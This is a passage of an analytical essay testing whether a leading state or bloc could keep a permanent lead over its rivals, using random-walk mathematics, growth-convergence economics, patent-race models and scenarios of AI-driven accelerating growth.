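In an example from Columbia University, the same result applies to an insurance company that earns a dollar a day and sometimes has to pay a claim. If claims cost as much on average as the company earns, it will eventually go bankrupt, and a large reserve only delays this. Likewise, when two sides grow equally fast on average, a large lead lasts longer but is eventually lost.

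The continuous version of the random walk, known as Brownian motion, gives an exact formula. UC San Diego's *MATH180C*, a course on random processes, proves that if such a process drifts away from a barrier at distance b, the chance that it ever reaches the barrier is e^(−2μb/σ²). MIT's *The Reflection Principle. The Distribution of the Maximum. Brownian motion with drift* (2013) refers readers to a direct proof in Sidney Resnick's textbook *Adventures in Stochastic Processes*. Parity is at distance ln R₀, so when the drift favours the leader,

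chance of ever reaching parity = R₀^(−2μ/σ²)

For a 10:1 lead and a volatility of 10 percent, this chance is 10 percent if μ is 0.5 percent and 1 percent if μ is 1 percent. Both results match the step-by-step version. With the smaller drift, the chance falls to 1 percent if the leader starts 100 times as strong. Volatility strongly affects the result because the formula squares it. If σ were 20 percent instead of 10, the chance for a 10:1 lead with a drift of 0.5 percent would be 56 percent rather than 10.

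If μ is zero, the formula gives a chance of 1. MIT shows separately that a driftless Brownian motion eventually reaches every level. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than necessary. In this model, a finite lead runs out even if followers only match the leader's growth on average.

A leader that needs its superiority only for a set time is in a very different position. Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, derives the chance that the process reaches the barrier within a given time. Applied to a 10:1 lead with a volatility of 10 percent, the formula gives these chances of parity:

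| Average growth | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower 1 point faster | 14% | over 99% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Equal | 2% | 47% | 82% | 100% |
| Leader 0.5 points faster | 0.6% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Leader 1 point faster | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A leader can be fairly safe for a century even if its follower grows somewhat faster. Over ten thousand years, the outcome depends mostly on which side grows faster on average. If that is the leader, nearly all the danger comes in the first thousand years, because after that the lead is usually too large for bad luck to undo.

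With steady growth, a 10:1 lead lasts 230 years against a follower growing one point faster. When chance affects growth, the average time to parity is still 230 years, but parity arrives sooner in 62 percent of cases, because a few very long-lasting leads pull the average up. If both sides have the same average growth rate, the average time to parity is infinite. *Capture of the Lamb*, by the physicists Redner and Krapivsky, describes the same mathematics using a lamb and a lion that both wander at random along a line. The lion is certain to catch the lamb eventually, yet the lamb's average lifetime is infinite, because the few lambs that survive for long have usually strayed far from the lion.

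*Infinite System of Random Walkers* (2020) notes that once the trailing of two random walkers has caught up, the two go on overtaking each other indefinitely. An ordinary state might likewise lose first place and regain it a century later, but a singleton that lost first place would no longer be a singleton.

A forecast of the average ratio can hide all this. UC San Diego points out that a quantity of this kind can shrink towards zero while its average grows without limit. With σ at 10 percent, the average ratio grows half a percentage point a year faster than the median. Suppose the average grows by 0.3 percent a year from 10:1. After a thousand years it is about 200:1, but the median has fallen to 1.35:1, so in half of all cases the ratio is even lower. A few cases with enormous leads account for the high average. The lead is certain to run out, even though the average ratio keeps growing.

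### Several followers at once

Most leaders have more than one follower. The slower followers matter less over time, while the fastest eventually becomes larger than all the others combined, even if it starts out tiny. Suppose the leader has 100 units and grows at 3 percent a year. Nine followers have 10 units each and grow at 2 percent, and a tenth has 1 unit and grows at 4 percent.

At the start, the leader is 1.1 times as strong as all ten followers combined. Since nine of them are falling behind, this ratio rises to 5.3 over 225 years. By then the follower that started smallest has caught up with the other nine combined, and it matches the leader after about 460 years. A leader that compared itself with its rivals as a group would see its position improve for more than two centuries, although the rival that would eventually overtake it was growing faster than the leader the whole time.

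Followers with equal growth rates can shorten the lead by combining. If n equal followers pool their strength, the leader's ratio over them is R₀/n. If a leader is 100 times as strong as each of ten followers, and they all grow one percentage point a year faster than it does, any one of them would take 461 years to match it. The ten together would take 230 years.

A leader can outmatch everyone else combined only if it holds more than half of the total. Forethought puts the United States at about a quarter of world output, which leaves the rest of the world with three times as much. Even a majority can be lost quickly if it is small. If the rest of the world grows one percentage point a year faster, a leader with 51 percent of the total keeps its majority for four years, one with 90 percent for 220 years, and one with 99 percent for about 460.

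The leader's rivals will not necessarily unite against it. They may distrust each other as much as they fear the leader, and some may prefer to side with it. But a leader that relied on these divisions would need them to last as long as its lead.

The leader's own side can divide too. Forethought imagines a hundred people who each control an equal share of the economy, in a world where growth accelerates so that the larger of two blocs can leave the smaller behind. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. If they kept forming the smallest possible majority, the leading bloc would shrink to two people after seven rounds. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

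Forethought thinks this danger would not necessarily stop a bloc from forming. The bloc's members might share an ideology that no smaller group within it could later rally around, or they might find a way to commit themselves never to split. A single country would have less to fear, since its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away, but a permanent lead would require the government to keep that power forever. If a leader does split into equal halves, each half immediately faces a rival of its own size, however large the original lead was and even if no follower has grown.

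### How much danger each extra rival adds

When luck decides who gets ahead, each extra rival makes the leader less safe, but by less than the one before. Redner and Krapivsky study a lamb pursued by several lions that all start on the same side of it. The lamb's chance of survival falls as a power of time. Each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, that chance falls by a factor of about 3 with one lion, 6 with two, 8 with three and 25 with ten.

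The lamb's mistakes help all the lions, so the lions are not independent threats. If the lamb stood still, they would be, and its chance of surviving two lions would be the square of its chance of surviving one. But a lamb that moves at random sometimes wanders away from both lions and sometimes towards both. In the same way, a leader's recession helps all of its followers, and its inventions put it further ahead of all of them.

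Having more rivals shortens the average time until one catches the leader. Ratzkin and Treibergs (2018) proved in *A Capture Problem in Brownian Motion and Eigenvalues of Spherical Domains* that this average is infinite with one, two or three pursuers and finite with four or more, assuming that all have the same volatility and none has a growth advantage. If a leader has a 10:1 lead over each of ten such rivals and the same 10 percent volatility as before, the chance that at least one catches up within a century is at most 21 percent, ten times the chance for a single rival.

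Most rivals never become a threat, though it is hard to know in advance which ones will. ben-Avraham, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Ordering of Random Walks*, examine the chance that the random walker that starts in last place has never taken the lead. For large groups, this chance falls very slowly over time. By their approximation, with a hundred walkers, making the wait ten times longer reduces it by only about a tenth. *Infinite System of Random Walkers* takes the number of walkers to infinity and finds that infinitely many of them lead at some point, but that they are a vanishingly small fraction of the total. The first to overtake the original leader need not be the one that started closest behind. A leader that tried to hold every rival down would therefore spend most of its effort on rivals that would never overtake it. If it watched only the runner-up, it could miss the rival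 that does.

New rivals also appear. If each newcomer has an independent 1 percent chance of ever overtaking the leader, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches one half after 69 newcomers and approaches certainty as more arrive. But if the first newcomer's chance is 1 percent and each later one's is half the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent, however many arrive.

Chances would shrink like this if newcomers always started from nothing while the leader kept growing, but not if newcomers could start with the latest technology or broke away from the leader with part of its wealth.

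### What "forever" requires

A large enough lead can be sufficient by itself for a limited time. Suppose a leader faces one follower that grows one percentage point a year faster, with a volatility of 10 percent, and wants no more than a 1 percent chance of parity within a century. It needs to start 33 times as strong, and can then let the follower grow freely. To keep the same 1 percent limit over a thousand years, it would need to start nearly 50 million times as strong, and no starting lead would be large enough to last forever.

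A permanent lead, unlike a long one, therefore requires the leader to grow faster on average than every present and future rival and any coalition they might form. Some risk remains even then, so the leader must also make the danger from all sources shrink over time. A steady risk of one in a thousand each year adds up to about 10 percent over a century, which a protector might accept, but to 63 percent over a thousand years. Premise 5, the requirement that the lead never run out, changes the problem far more than any plausible difference in the size of the lead does.

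Equal growth might be enough for a practically permanent lead if something pulled the ratio back after a run of bad luck, which nothing does in the random walk. Suppose followers slow down as they approach the leader and speed up as they fall behind, so that the ratio keeps returning to about 10:1 and mostly stays between 7:1 and 14:1. Chance would still bring it to parity eventually, but with a volatility of 10 percent a year, the average wait would be tens of trillions of years.

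History may not show which description is right. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, modelled income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They found that some countries converge so slowly that even a century of data might not show them converging or diverging. Their forecasts for the next hundred years have very wide margins of error, even though the model pools data from all the countries.

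Real leads can also change more suddenly than the random walk allows. In the model, the ratio passes through 5:1 and 3:1 on its way from 10:1 to parity, which gives the leader time to respond. Pritchett and Summers find that growth in developing countries often changes abruptly, and that fast-growing countries are more likely to slow down sharply than to speed up. A sudden slowdown in a follower would help the leader, but a civil war in the leading state or a rival's breakthrough in weapons could remove most of a lead within months.

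The model also treats power as a single number. Forethought makes the same simplification but objects to it because an economy needs many products and no country makes all of them. Semiconductor production, for example, depends on firms in several countries, so a leader with far greater total output may still need something only a follower can supply. Military strength has many parts too. Suppose a leader is ten times as strong as its follower overall but only twice as strong in the one field that would decide a war, and the follower grows one percentage point a year faster in everything. After 69 years, the leader would lose its advantage in that field while still being five times as strong overall.

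## Catch-up by copying

Chance can end a lead even if followers only match the leader's growth on average. Premise 3 makes the stronger claim that followers tend to grow faster. Economists have tested this claim for decades under the name of convergence, the narrowing of income differences between countries. In theory, a follower grows faster because it has less capital, so each new machine adds more to its output, and because it can copy what the leader had to discover.

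### Less capital and more to copy

In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, capital (machines, buildings, roads and tools) has diminishing returns. A country's thousandth production line adds much less to its output than its first. *Is GDP a kind of factory?*, an essay on how economists test the model, compares it to a hundredth wrench, which has little use as a tool.

The effect can be large. In a common version of the model, output rises with the cube root of capital. A follower with the leader's technology but an eighth of its capital per worker then produces half as much per worker, so each unit of its capital yields four times as much output as the leader's. If both countries invest a fifth of their output, the leader's capital is worth three years of its output, and 5 percent of capital wears out every year, then the leader's capital grows by 1.7 percent a year and the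 follower's by 21.7 percent. This adds about 0.6 percent a year to the leader's output and 7.2 percent to the follower's.

The follower's advantage shrinks as its capital accumulates. If it keeps investing the same share of output as the leader, its output per worker approaches the leader's. If it invests a tenth of its output, it ends up at 71 percent of the leader's level, and if it invests two fifths, at 141 percent. A follower can therefore overtake a leader with the same technology only by permanently investing a larger share of its output than the leader does.

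The case for copying goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied how Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain. He argued in the 1950s that backwardness had advantages, because a latecomer could install modern machinery without repeating the trial and error behind it. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps formalised a similar idea in 1966. In their model, a country's technology improves faster the further it is behind the best available, and a better-educated workforce speeds this up. Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin later added that followers copy the easiest ideas first, so copying becomes more expensive as fewer uncopied ideas remain, and the follower slows down as it approaches the leader.

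Technology explains only part of the difference between rich and poor countries. Schoellman's *Accounting for Cross-Country Income Differences Revisited* attributes 55 to 70 percent of the differences in output per worker to capital and skills, compared with 30 percent under the older method. If those shares apply to the logarithm of a tenfold difference, a follower that adopted all of the leader's techniques but acquired no additional machines or education would still produce only about 20 to 28 percent as much per worker as the leader.

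### A model of partial catch-up

A simple model shows what copying does to a lead. The leader grows at a rate g. The follower grows at a rate i through its own efforts, and copying adds more the further it is behind. If R is again the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's,

follower's growth = i + λ(R − 1)

where λ sets how fast the follower copies. At parity there is nothing left to copy, and the second term is zero. The ratio stops changing when both sides grow equally fast, which happens at

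R* = 1 + (g − i)/λ

If g is 3 percent, i is 1 percent and λ is 2 percent, the ratio settles at 2:1. Copying then adds two percentage points to the follower's growth, which brings it up to the leader's rate, and the follower stays 23 years behind forever. If λ is 1 percent instead, the ratio settles at 3:1.

The table starts from a 5:1 lead, with the leader growing at 3 percent a year.

| Follower's own growth (i) | Copying rate (λ) | Ratio after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the end |
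|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 3% | 2% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 4% | 2% | 1.9 | 1.1 | follower ahead 1.3:1 | follower ahead 1.5:1 |

In the first row, the follower starts out growing at 9 percent a year, three times as fast as the leader. It would reach parity in 27 years if those rates lasted, but it never catches up. Because a follower can grow faster than the leader for a century and still end up with half the leader's output, premise 4, that any finite margin runs out, does not follow from premise 3.

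Copying alone cannot take a follower past the leader. If the follower's own growth equals the leader's, as in the third row, it gets ever closer but never catches up. It overtakes only if its own growth is higher. In the last row, it overtakes after about 59 years, compared with 161 without copying. The table assumes that the old leader then starts copying at the same rate, so the old leader never falls more than a third behind.

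A leader can raise its ratio to the follower from 2:1 to 3:1 either by halving the rate at which the follower copies or by raising its own growth from 3 to 5 percent. In either case, the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. If the leader restricts copying, the follower ends up a third poorer than it would have been. If the leader speeds up, the follower eventually becomes richer than it would have been, because it copies a faster-growing leader.

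Chance can erase a lead even when the ratio settles. With a volatility of 10 percent a year, a leader whose ratio tends to return to 2:1 falls to parity after about 200 years on average. If halving λ makes the ratio return to 3:1, the average rises to about 735 years, but a permanent lead would need the ratio to settle far higher or to keep growing.

The model exaggerates how much very poor followers can copy. At a ratio of 25:1 with λ at 2 percent, the modeled follower grows at 49 percent a year. A country with few engineers and unreliable electricity cannot use most of the techniques it could in principle copy. One way to allow for this is to replace λ(R − 1) with λ(1 − 1/R), so that copying never adds more than λ to the follower's growth.

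With this ceiling, a cut in copying can have a much larger effect. If the follower's own growth is two points below the leader's, the ratio settles at 2:1 when λ is 4 percent and at 3:1 when it is 3 percent. When λ is 2 percent or less, the follower can never copy fast enough to keep up, and the ratio grows without limit. A leader that cut λ below 2 percent would not have to restrict copying any further to keep widening the ratio, as long as its own growth stayed ahead.

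### What countries have done

Income per head in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Britain's growth rate was on average only about 0.7 percentage points higher, but the difference lasted for more than two centuries. This fits the model with a ceiling better than the simpler one, in which Mali would have grown very fast because it was so far from the frontier.

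Mali fit a wider pattern. VoxEU's *It’s too soon for optimism about convergence* compares 29 high-income, 68 middle-income and 51 low-income countries between 1960 and 2010. The high-income countries typically grew fastest and the low-income ones slowest.

Choosing the wrong countries can easily produce the opposite result. In 1986 the economist William Baumol reported that 16 countries had converged between 1870 and 1979, but his data covered only countries that were rich by the end of the period (Barro 2012, *Convergence and Modernization Revisited*). Bradford De Long found no such convergence among 22 countries selected by their income in 1870. Forethought's examples of catch-up growth, Japan and China, have the same problem as evidence for premise 3. They come to mind because they grew so fast, and a leader in 1950 could not have known which of its many followers would do so.

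Barro studies conditional convergence, which compares countries after allowing for lasting differences in schooling, saving, birth rates, the quality of institutions and the like. In data on 80 countries since the 1960s, he finds that a country closes about 1.7 percent of the remaining distance each year. The rate is 2.4 percent for 28 countries since 1870, and it is the same for the 34 countries in the revised version of his paper. Economists call a 2 percent rate the "iron law of convergence". At that rate, half of the distance disappears in 35 years and 90 percent in 115.

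That distance is to the follower's own long-run level, which may differ from the leader's. Barro warns that places such as North Korea might not converge at all unless their institutions and education improved. In the diffusion model, each country approaches its own R*. If a follower starts at 10:1 and its own characteristics would eventually bring it to 2:1, then under the iron law it reaches about 4.5:1 after 35 years and 2.3:1 after 115. It reaches parity only if it resembles the leader in everything else that matters for growth.

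Barro also finds that the spread of incomes among 25 countries has been fairly stable since 1870, even though countries tended to converge. This is possible because wars, crises and lucky discoveries keep pushing countries apart while convergence pulls them together. The spread did fall from the late 1970s in a group of 34 countries that included China and India, especially when Barro weighted countries by population.

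### The catch-up that began in the 1990s

Around 2000, poorer countries began to catch up even when the comparison isn't adjusted for their different characteristics. Economists call this unconditional convergence, and it is closer to what premise 3 requires. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) finds a trend towards it since 1990 and convergence itself since 2000. Poorer countries fell behind at about 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, but caught up at about 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. Even at that rate, halving the gap would take about a century.

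Kremer and colleagues attribute the change both to faster growth in poorer countries and to slower growth in the richest ones. Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, date it to the mid-1990s and attribute it mainly to faster growth in developing countries, where growth had also become steadier. The size of the effect depends on the data and the years chosen. *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, a separate re-estimate, gives a convergence rate of 0.36 percent a year for 2000 to 2019. At that rate, halving the income gap would take about 190 years.

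Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, doubt that much changed. Their objection concerns country fixed effects, which are constants that let each country have its own long-run income level for unmeasured reasons. Suppose two countries have both reached their long-run levels, one three times as rich as the other, and both grow at 2 percent a year. The poorer one does not grow faster, so a comparison without fixed effects finds no convergence. Yet if a war halved either country's income, that country might recover most of the loss within a few decades.

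Acemoglu and Molina estimated each country separately and found that 88 percent moved back towards their own path after a disturbance. The median country closed about 4 percent of the distance a year. Pooling the same data without fixed effects gave a rate very close to zero. When they repeated the estimates for each decade, individual countries' tendency to return to their own paths had hardly changed. All of the apparent shift towards convergence came from changes in the bias of the pooled estimate.

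Barro has the opposite worry, that fixed effects make convergence look too fast when the data cover only a few decades. A country's estimated long-run level is then partly an average of its own recent ups and downs, so even random fluctuations look like a return to that level. He considers fixed effects more suitable for data that cover a century or more, and expects a serious overstatement with 20 or even 40 years. Acemoglu and Molina had 46 periods per country on average, so their 4 percent may be too high, though this would not explain why pooling the data gives zero.

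This dispute matters less to a leader than to economists, because Acemoglu and Molina's result concerns how quickly a country returns to its own path, which may lie far below the leader's. If they are right, a follower that has just lost a war may recover faster than the iron law implies, but we can't tell from its recovery whether it will later catch the leader.

### Signs of a stall

In *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (January 2026), Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian retracted the main conclusion of their "new era" paper. According to *Is GDP a kind of factory?*, they now hold that the trend has reversed and poor countries are falling behind again. The same essay discusses the writer David Oks's explanation that China's industrial expansion raised demand for copper, iron, oil and soybeans, which enriched the countries that exported them. When Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s, their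 growth collapsed. If Oks is right, much of the catch-up came from selling raw materials at high prices and had little to do with copying.

World Bank figures support this. Since 2014, income per head in developing economies other than China and India has grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than in wealthy ones. Almost half of developing economies have not narrowed the gap with advanced economies since 2019, according to the Bank's June 2026 forecast, reported in Business Times Uganda's *World Bank Warns Nearly Half of Developing Economies Are Falling Behind*.

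The two countries that the World Bank sets aside matter most to a leader, though, because an average over a hundred small economies is little help in judging the rival that might overtake it. Followers in general do not reliably grow faster than the leader, so premise 3 is false as a general rule about countries. The argument can still work with a weaker premise, that at least one large follower will grow faster for long enough. China has already grown faster for decades, and a leader that needs a permanent lead has to expect other countries to do the same.

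The leader also has some influence over how fast others copy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu, argues that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under exceptional conditions during the Cold War. The United States gave them military protection, aid, technology and access to its markets, and largely tolerated their protectionism, because their success served its strategic interests. Liu thinks most developing countries can no longer count on such help, now that security concerns affect trade and technology policy. In the diffusion model, US support partly explains why λ was high for these three countries.

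A follower can also narrow the gap because richer countries slow down. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026) estimates the income that each country's investment, population and education would support. Countries above that level tend to grow slowly afterwards, and the paper attributes close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to this falling back. A leader that falls back loses some of its lead even if no follower speeds up, but its lead grows if a rich follower is the one falling back.

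Britain, a rich follower, seems to have recently fallen further behind the United States rather than catching up. According to interest.co.nz, British output fell from 21.5 percent of American output in 2007 to 13.2 percent in 2026. A weaker pound probably explains part of the change. But British income per head also fell, from 81 percent of the American level in 2016 to 72 percent in 2026. Britain slipped further behind even though it had access to nearly all American technology throughout and could copy it.

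### Income per head is not power

Nearly all of this evidence concerns income per head, but a contest between countries depends more on their total resources. In Mearsheimer's projection, China would be nearly twice as wealthy as the United States with only half the American income per head. Partial catch-up in income per head, which looked reassuring in the diffusion model, is therefore enough for a populous follower to overtake the leader in total wealth.

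Total output is also a flawed measure of power. A populous country needs more of its output to feed and house its people, which leaves a smaller share for weapons or research. *Is GDP a kind of factory?* adds that rich countries' output includes much that has little to do with productive capacity, such as high rents on expensive land and growing administrative work. A leader's output can therefore rise because housing costs more, without making the country harder to defeat.

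The essay cites a study by Kieran McQuinn and Karl Whelan, which found that the ratio of capital to output approached its long-run level at about 7 percent a year, much faster than the 1 to 2 percent that studies of income usually report. At that rate, the ratio covers half the distance in about ten years rather than 35 or more. A follower might therefore rebuild its factories and railways long before it caught up in income, so a leader that destroyed them might not gain lasting safety.

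Economists disagree about whether China has already overtaken the United States. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, objects to comparisons by Paul Krugman and others that correct for China's lower prices. With that correction, China's economy became the larger one in 2017. Frankel prefers ordinary exchange rates because they reflect how much each country's money can buy abroad, for example when the two compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island. But domestic prices matter more for soldiers' wages and weapons built at home. A leader could therefore fall behind in what it can buy at home while still being ahead in what it can buy abroad.

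### When followers leapfrog and when they give up

A follower that has copied everything has to make discoveries of its own to get ahead. It may not try if the leader seems certain to make them first. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues study this choice in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, which models two firms that want the same patent.

In their simplest case, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. A firm alone in the race would expect a profit, but if two firms both continued to the end, both would expect a loss. The firm that started first always has more experience. At some point it would have enough to expect a profit even if its rival continued, while the rival would still expect a loss and would drop out. The rival can foresee this, so it drops out at the beginning. Even a tiny head start is enough to make the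 rival drop out, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first.

The result changes if the follower can jump ahead. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patent itself. A firm that has spent less time on the preliminary invention may still finish it first. It then becomes the favourite, and the former leader may be the one to drop out.

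In a numerical example, the patent is worth 100. In the second stage, a firm has a 10 percent chance of success each year and spends 5 a year. If firms discount future profits at 5 percent a year, being alone in the second stage is worth 33, while sharing it with a rival is worth 20 to each. In the first stage, each firm also has a 10 percent chance of success each year but spends 3 a year. Both compete at the start because a 10 percent chance of gaining 33 is worth slightly more than the 3 they spend. Once one firm has made the preliminary invention, the other can gain only 20. A 10 percent chance of that is worth 2 a year, which is less than the cost, so the firm gives up.

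Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. In another version of the model, firms see each other's progress only after a delay, and a follower can use that time to catch up before the leader responds. As the delay approaches zero, even a small lead is again enough to make the follower give up. A leader that can watch its followers closely may therefore keep them out of a race without slowing anyone's research, because it would respond in time. In both versions, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and followers drop out when one firm is far enough ahead.

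This is a reason to doubt premise 6, since followers might stop competing without the leader interfering. But the model leaves out much of what matters between states. A firm that loses a patent race loses only its research costs and the profit it hoped for, while a state that loses an arms race may lose its independence. In the example, if a rival's victory also did the losing firm harm worth 40, the firm would keep competing after the rival had completed the first stage. It would expect a net loss, but a smaller one than if it gave up.

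A follower that drops out can also copy the result later. Patents discourage this, but they may not deter a rival government. A leader that wants a permanent lead also has to win more than one race. If it had a 95 percent chance of winning each race, independent of the others, it would more likely than not lose at least one of the first 14. Its earlier lead may not help much in the next race. The *Dreadnought* made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, so Germany could compete in building modern ones without first matching the fleet Britain had built up over decades.

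## When growth accelerates and the leader pulls away

In the cases so far, the leader's size has either not affected its growth or slowed it, as when each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger economy grows faster than the smaller one. The margin then widens by itself, the reverse of premise 4, which says that any finite margin runs out.

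### What could make growth speed up

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual model as

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is the level of output or capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and two economies that follow the equation keep the same ratio forever. If r is less than 1, the percentage rate falls as A rises, so the smaller economy gains on the larger. With r at one half and k at 1, economies that start at 4 and 1 reach 9 and 4 after two units of time, and the ratio falls from 4 to 2.25. If r is more than 1, the larger economy grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio rises.

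World output seems to have grown superexponentially for most of history. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses rough figures in which the growth rate first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. More ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output stopped producing extra workers. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2 percent a year.

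AI that could do all labour, with robots for physical work, would restore this loop, because an economy can use its output to add AI systems and robots much faster than it can raise people. Suppose an automated economy doubles its factories, robots and AI workers. Its output also doubles, so the next doubling takes the same time, and growth is fast but only exponential. If the AI workers' research also makes each machine a fifth more productive in the meantime, output rises to 2.4 times its earlier level and the next doubling takes a sixth less time.

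The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself, while automating research might not. Research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth becomes superexponential if two feedback loops together outweigh this growing difficulty. Discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere make output infinite within six years, so in practice the model would stop applying before then.

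Most economists do not expect anything like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 of them between October 2025 and February 2026. Their typical forecast was for the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. They gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people can. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for 2050. Some pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and factories, and to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity.

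In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) emphasises weak links, the tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back all the others. If a product takes ten hours of human work and AI does nine of them instantly, output per worker rises tenfold and then stops rising until a machine can do the tenth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this idea into a model of the American economy. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their figures imply that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

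These forecasts are about whether and when growth will accelerate. They leave open what would happen to a lead if it did, because a weak link that machines eventually take over only delays the acceleration.

### Two economies with the same growth law

Davidson applied the idea to rival countries in his essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world. He uses the case in which r is 2, where output follows

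Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

and Y₀ is output at the start. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Let k be 1, and let two isolated economies, with no trade or copying between them, start at 2 and 1. In the table, one unit of time is 67 years, which makes the leader's initial growth rate 3 percent a year.

| Time (t) | Years | Leader's output | Leader's growth | Follower's output | Follower's growth | Ratio |
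|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3% | 1 | 1.5% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 4 | 6% | 1.33 | 2.0% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 27 | 10 | 15% | 1.67 | 2.5% | 6 |
| 0.45 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 1.82 | 2.7% | 11 |
| 0.49 | 33 | 100 | 150% | 1.96 | 2.9% | 51 |

The leader does nothing to the follower, which nearly doubles its output and grows faster every year. Both follow the same growth law and differ only in their starting points. If the leader has always followed this law, the follower stays 33 years behind it, but the leader's output grows by a much larger factor in the last 33 years than in the 33 before.

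A modest lead becomes overwhelming only if growth gets fast enough. Forethought considers a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large. At 7 percent growth, the top of the economists' range, it would be only about 2.6 times as large.

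No economy will produce an infinite amount. Ord expects acceleration to end when the feedback loop cannot get shorter, since designing and training a new model takes some minimum time. Growth might then continue at a very high but constant rate before levelling off. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's therefore rises only while growth is accelerating.

Premise 4 also reverses under superexponential growth that stays finite at every date. Ord gives the example of dA/dt = A log A, where the ratio between leader and rival squares each time their growth rates double. A 2:1 lead becomes 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1.

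Acceleration also makes early luck more important, because a leader that loses first place can no longer count on regaining it by chance. If a civil war put the leader behind early on, its rival would then grow faster, and the former leader might never catch up.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries trade, so a trading bloc can grow as one economy. If all the countries outside the United States traded freely with each other, they would form the larger economy, and under the growth law they would grow faster than the United States. With k at 1 in the equation, an isolated United States grows from 1 to 1.4 in 0.3 units of time, while the rest of the world grows from 3 to 30. The American share falls from 25 percent to less than 5 percent.

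Forethought concludes that a leader would first need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. As a precedent, it cites Britain, whose share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the ratio of United States output to the rest of the world's also grew by a factor of eight, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of the total. The same gain would give China two thirds. The analogy is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92 percent of output to everyone else.

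The United States and its allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce about 50.5 percent of world output, by Forethought's figures. Their combined output is only 2 percent larger than the rest of the world's, which amounts to a lead of eight months at 3 percent growth. For an eight-month lead to give them 99 percent of world output, growth would have to accelerate until output doubled about every five weeks.

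A leader with a comfortable majority of world output might still depend on foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines American firms need to produce advanced chips. Forethought grants that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third, but if every country lost two thirds, a leader with over half of world output would still have over half. The loss would also be brief if output later doubled at least once a year. The leader could reduce its dependence gradually, or get better terms by threatening to stop trading.

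This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of it while the rest of the world lost half, their outputs would be equal.

A bloc that excluded the rest of the world would also set a precedent for excluding some of its own members. In Forethought's example, 51 people out of 100 shut out the other 49, and the 51 could then split again. Forethought notes that some might accept this risk, as people who stage a coup do even though they make later coups more likely. The danger lasts only as long as growth keeps accelerating. If the 51 split 26 against 25, the larger side starts 4 percent ahead, and that lead stays at 4 percent if growth has already settled at a constant rate, however fast.

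### Copying when everything speeds up

Forethought thinks the most convincing objection is that rivals can copy the leader. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer, and Forethought thinks that even this made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output, and anyone who obtains a robot or a chip can take it apart.

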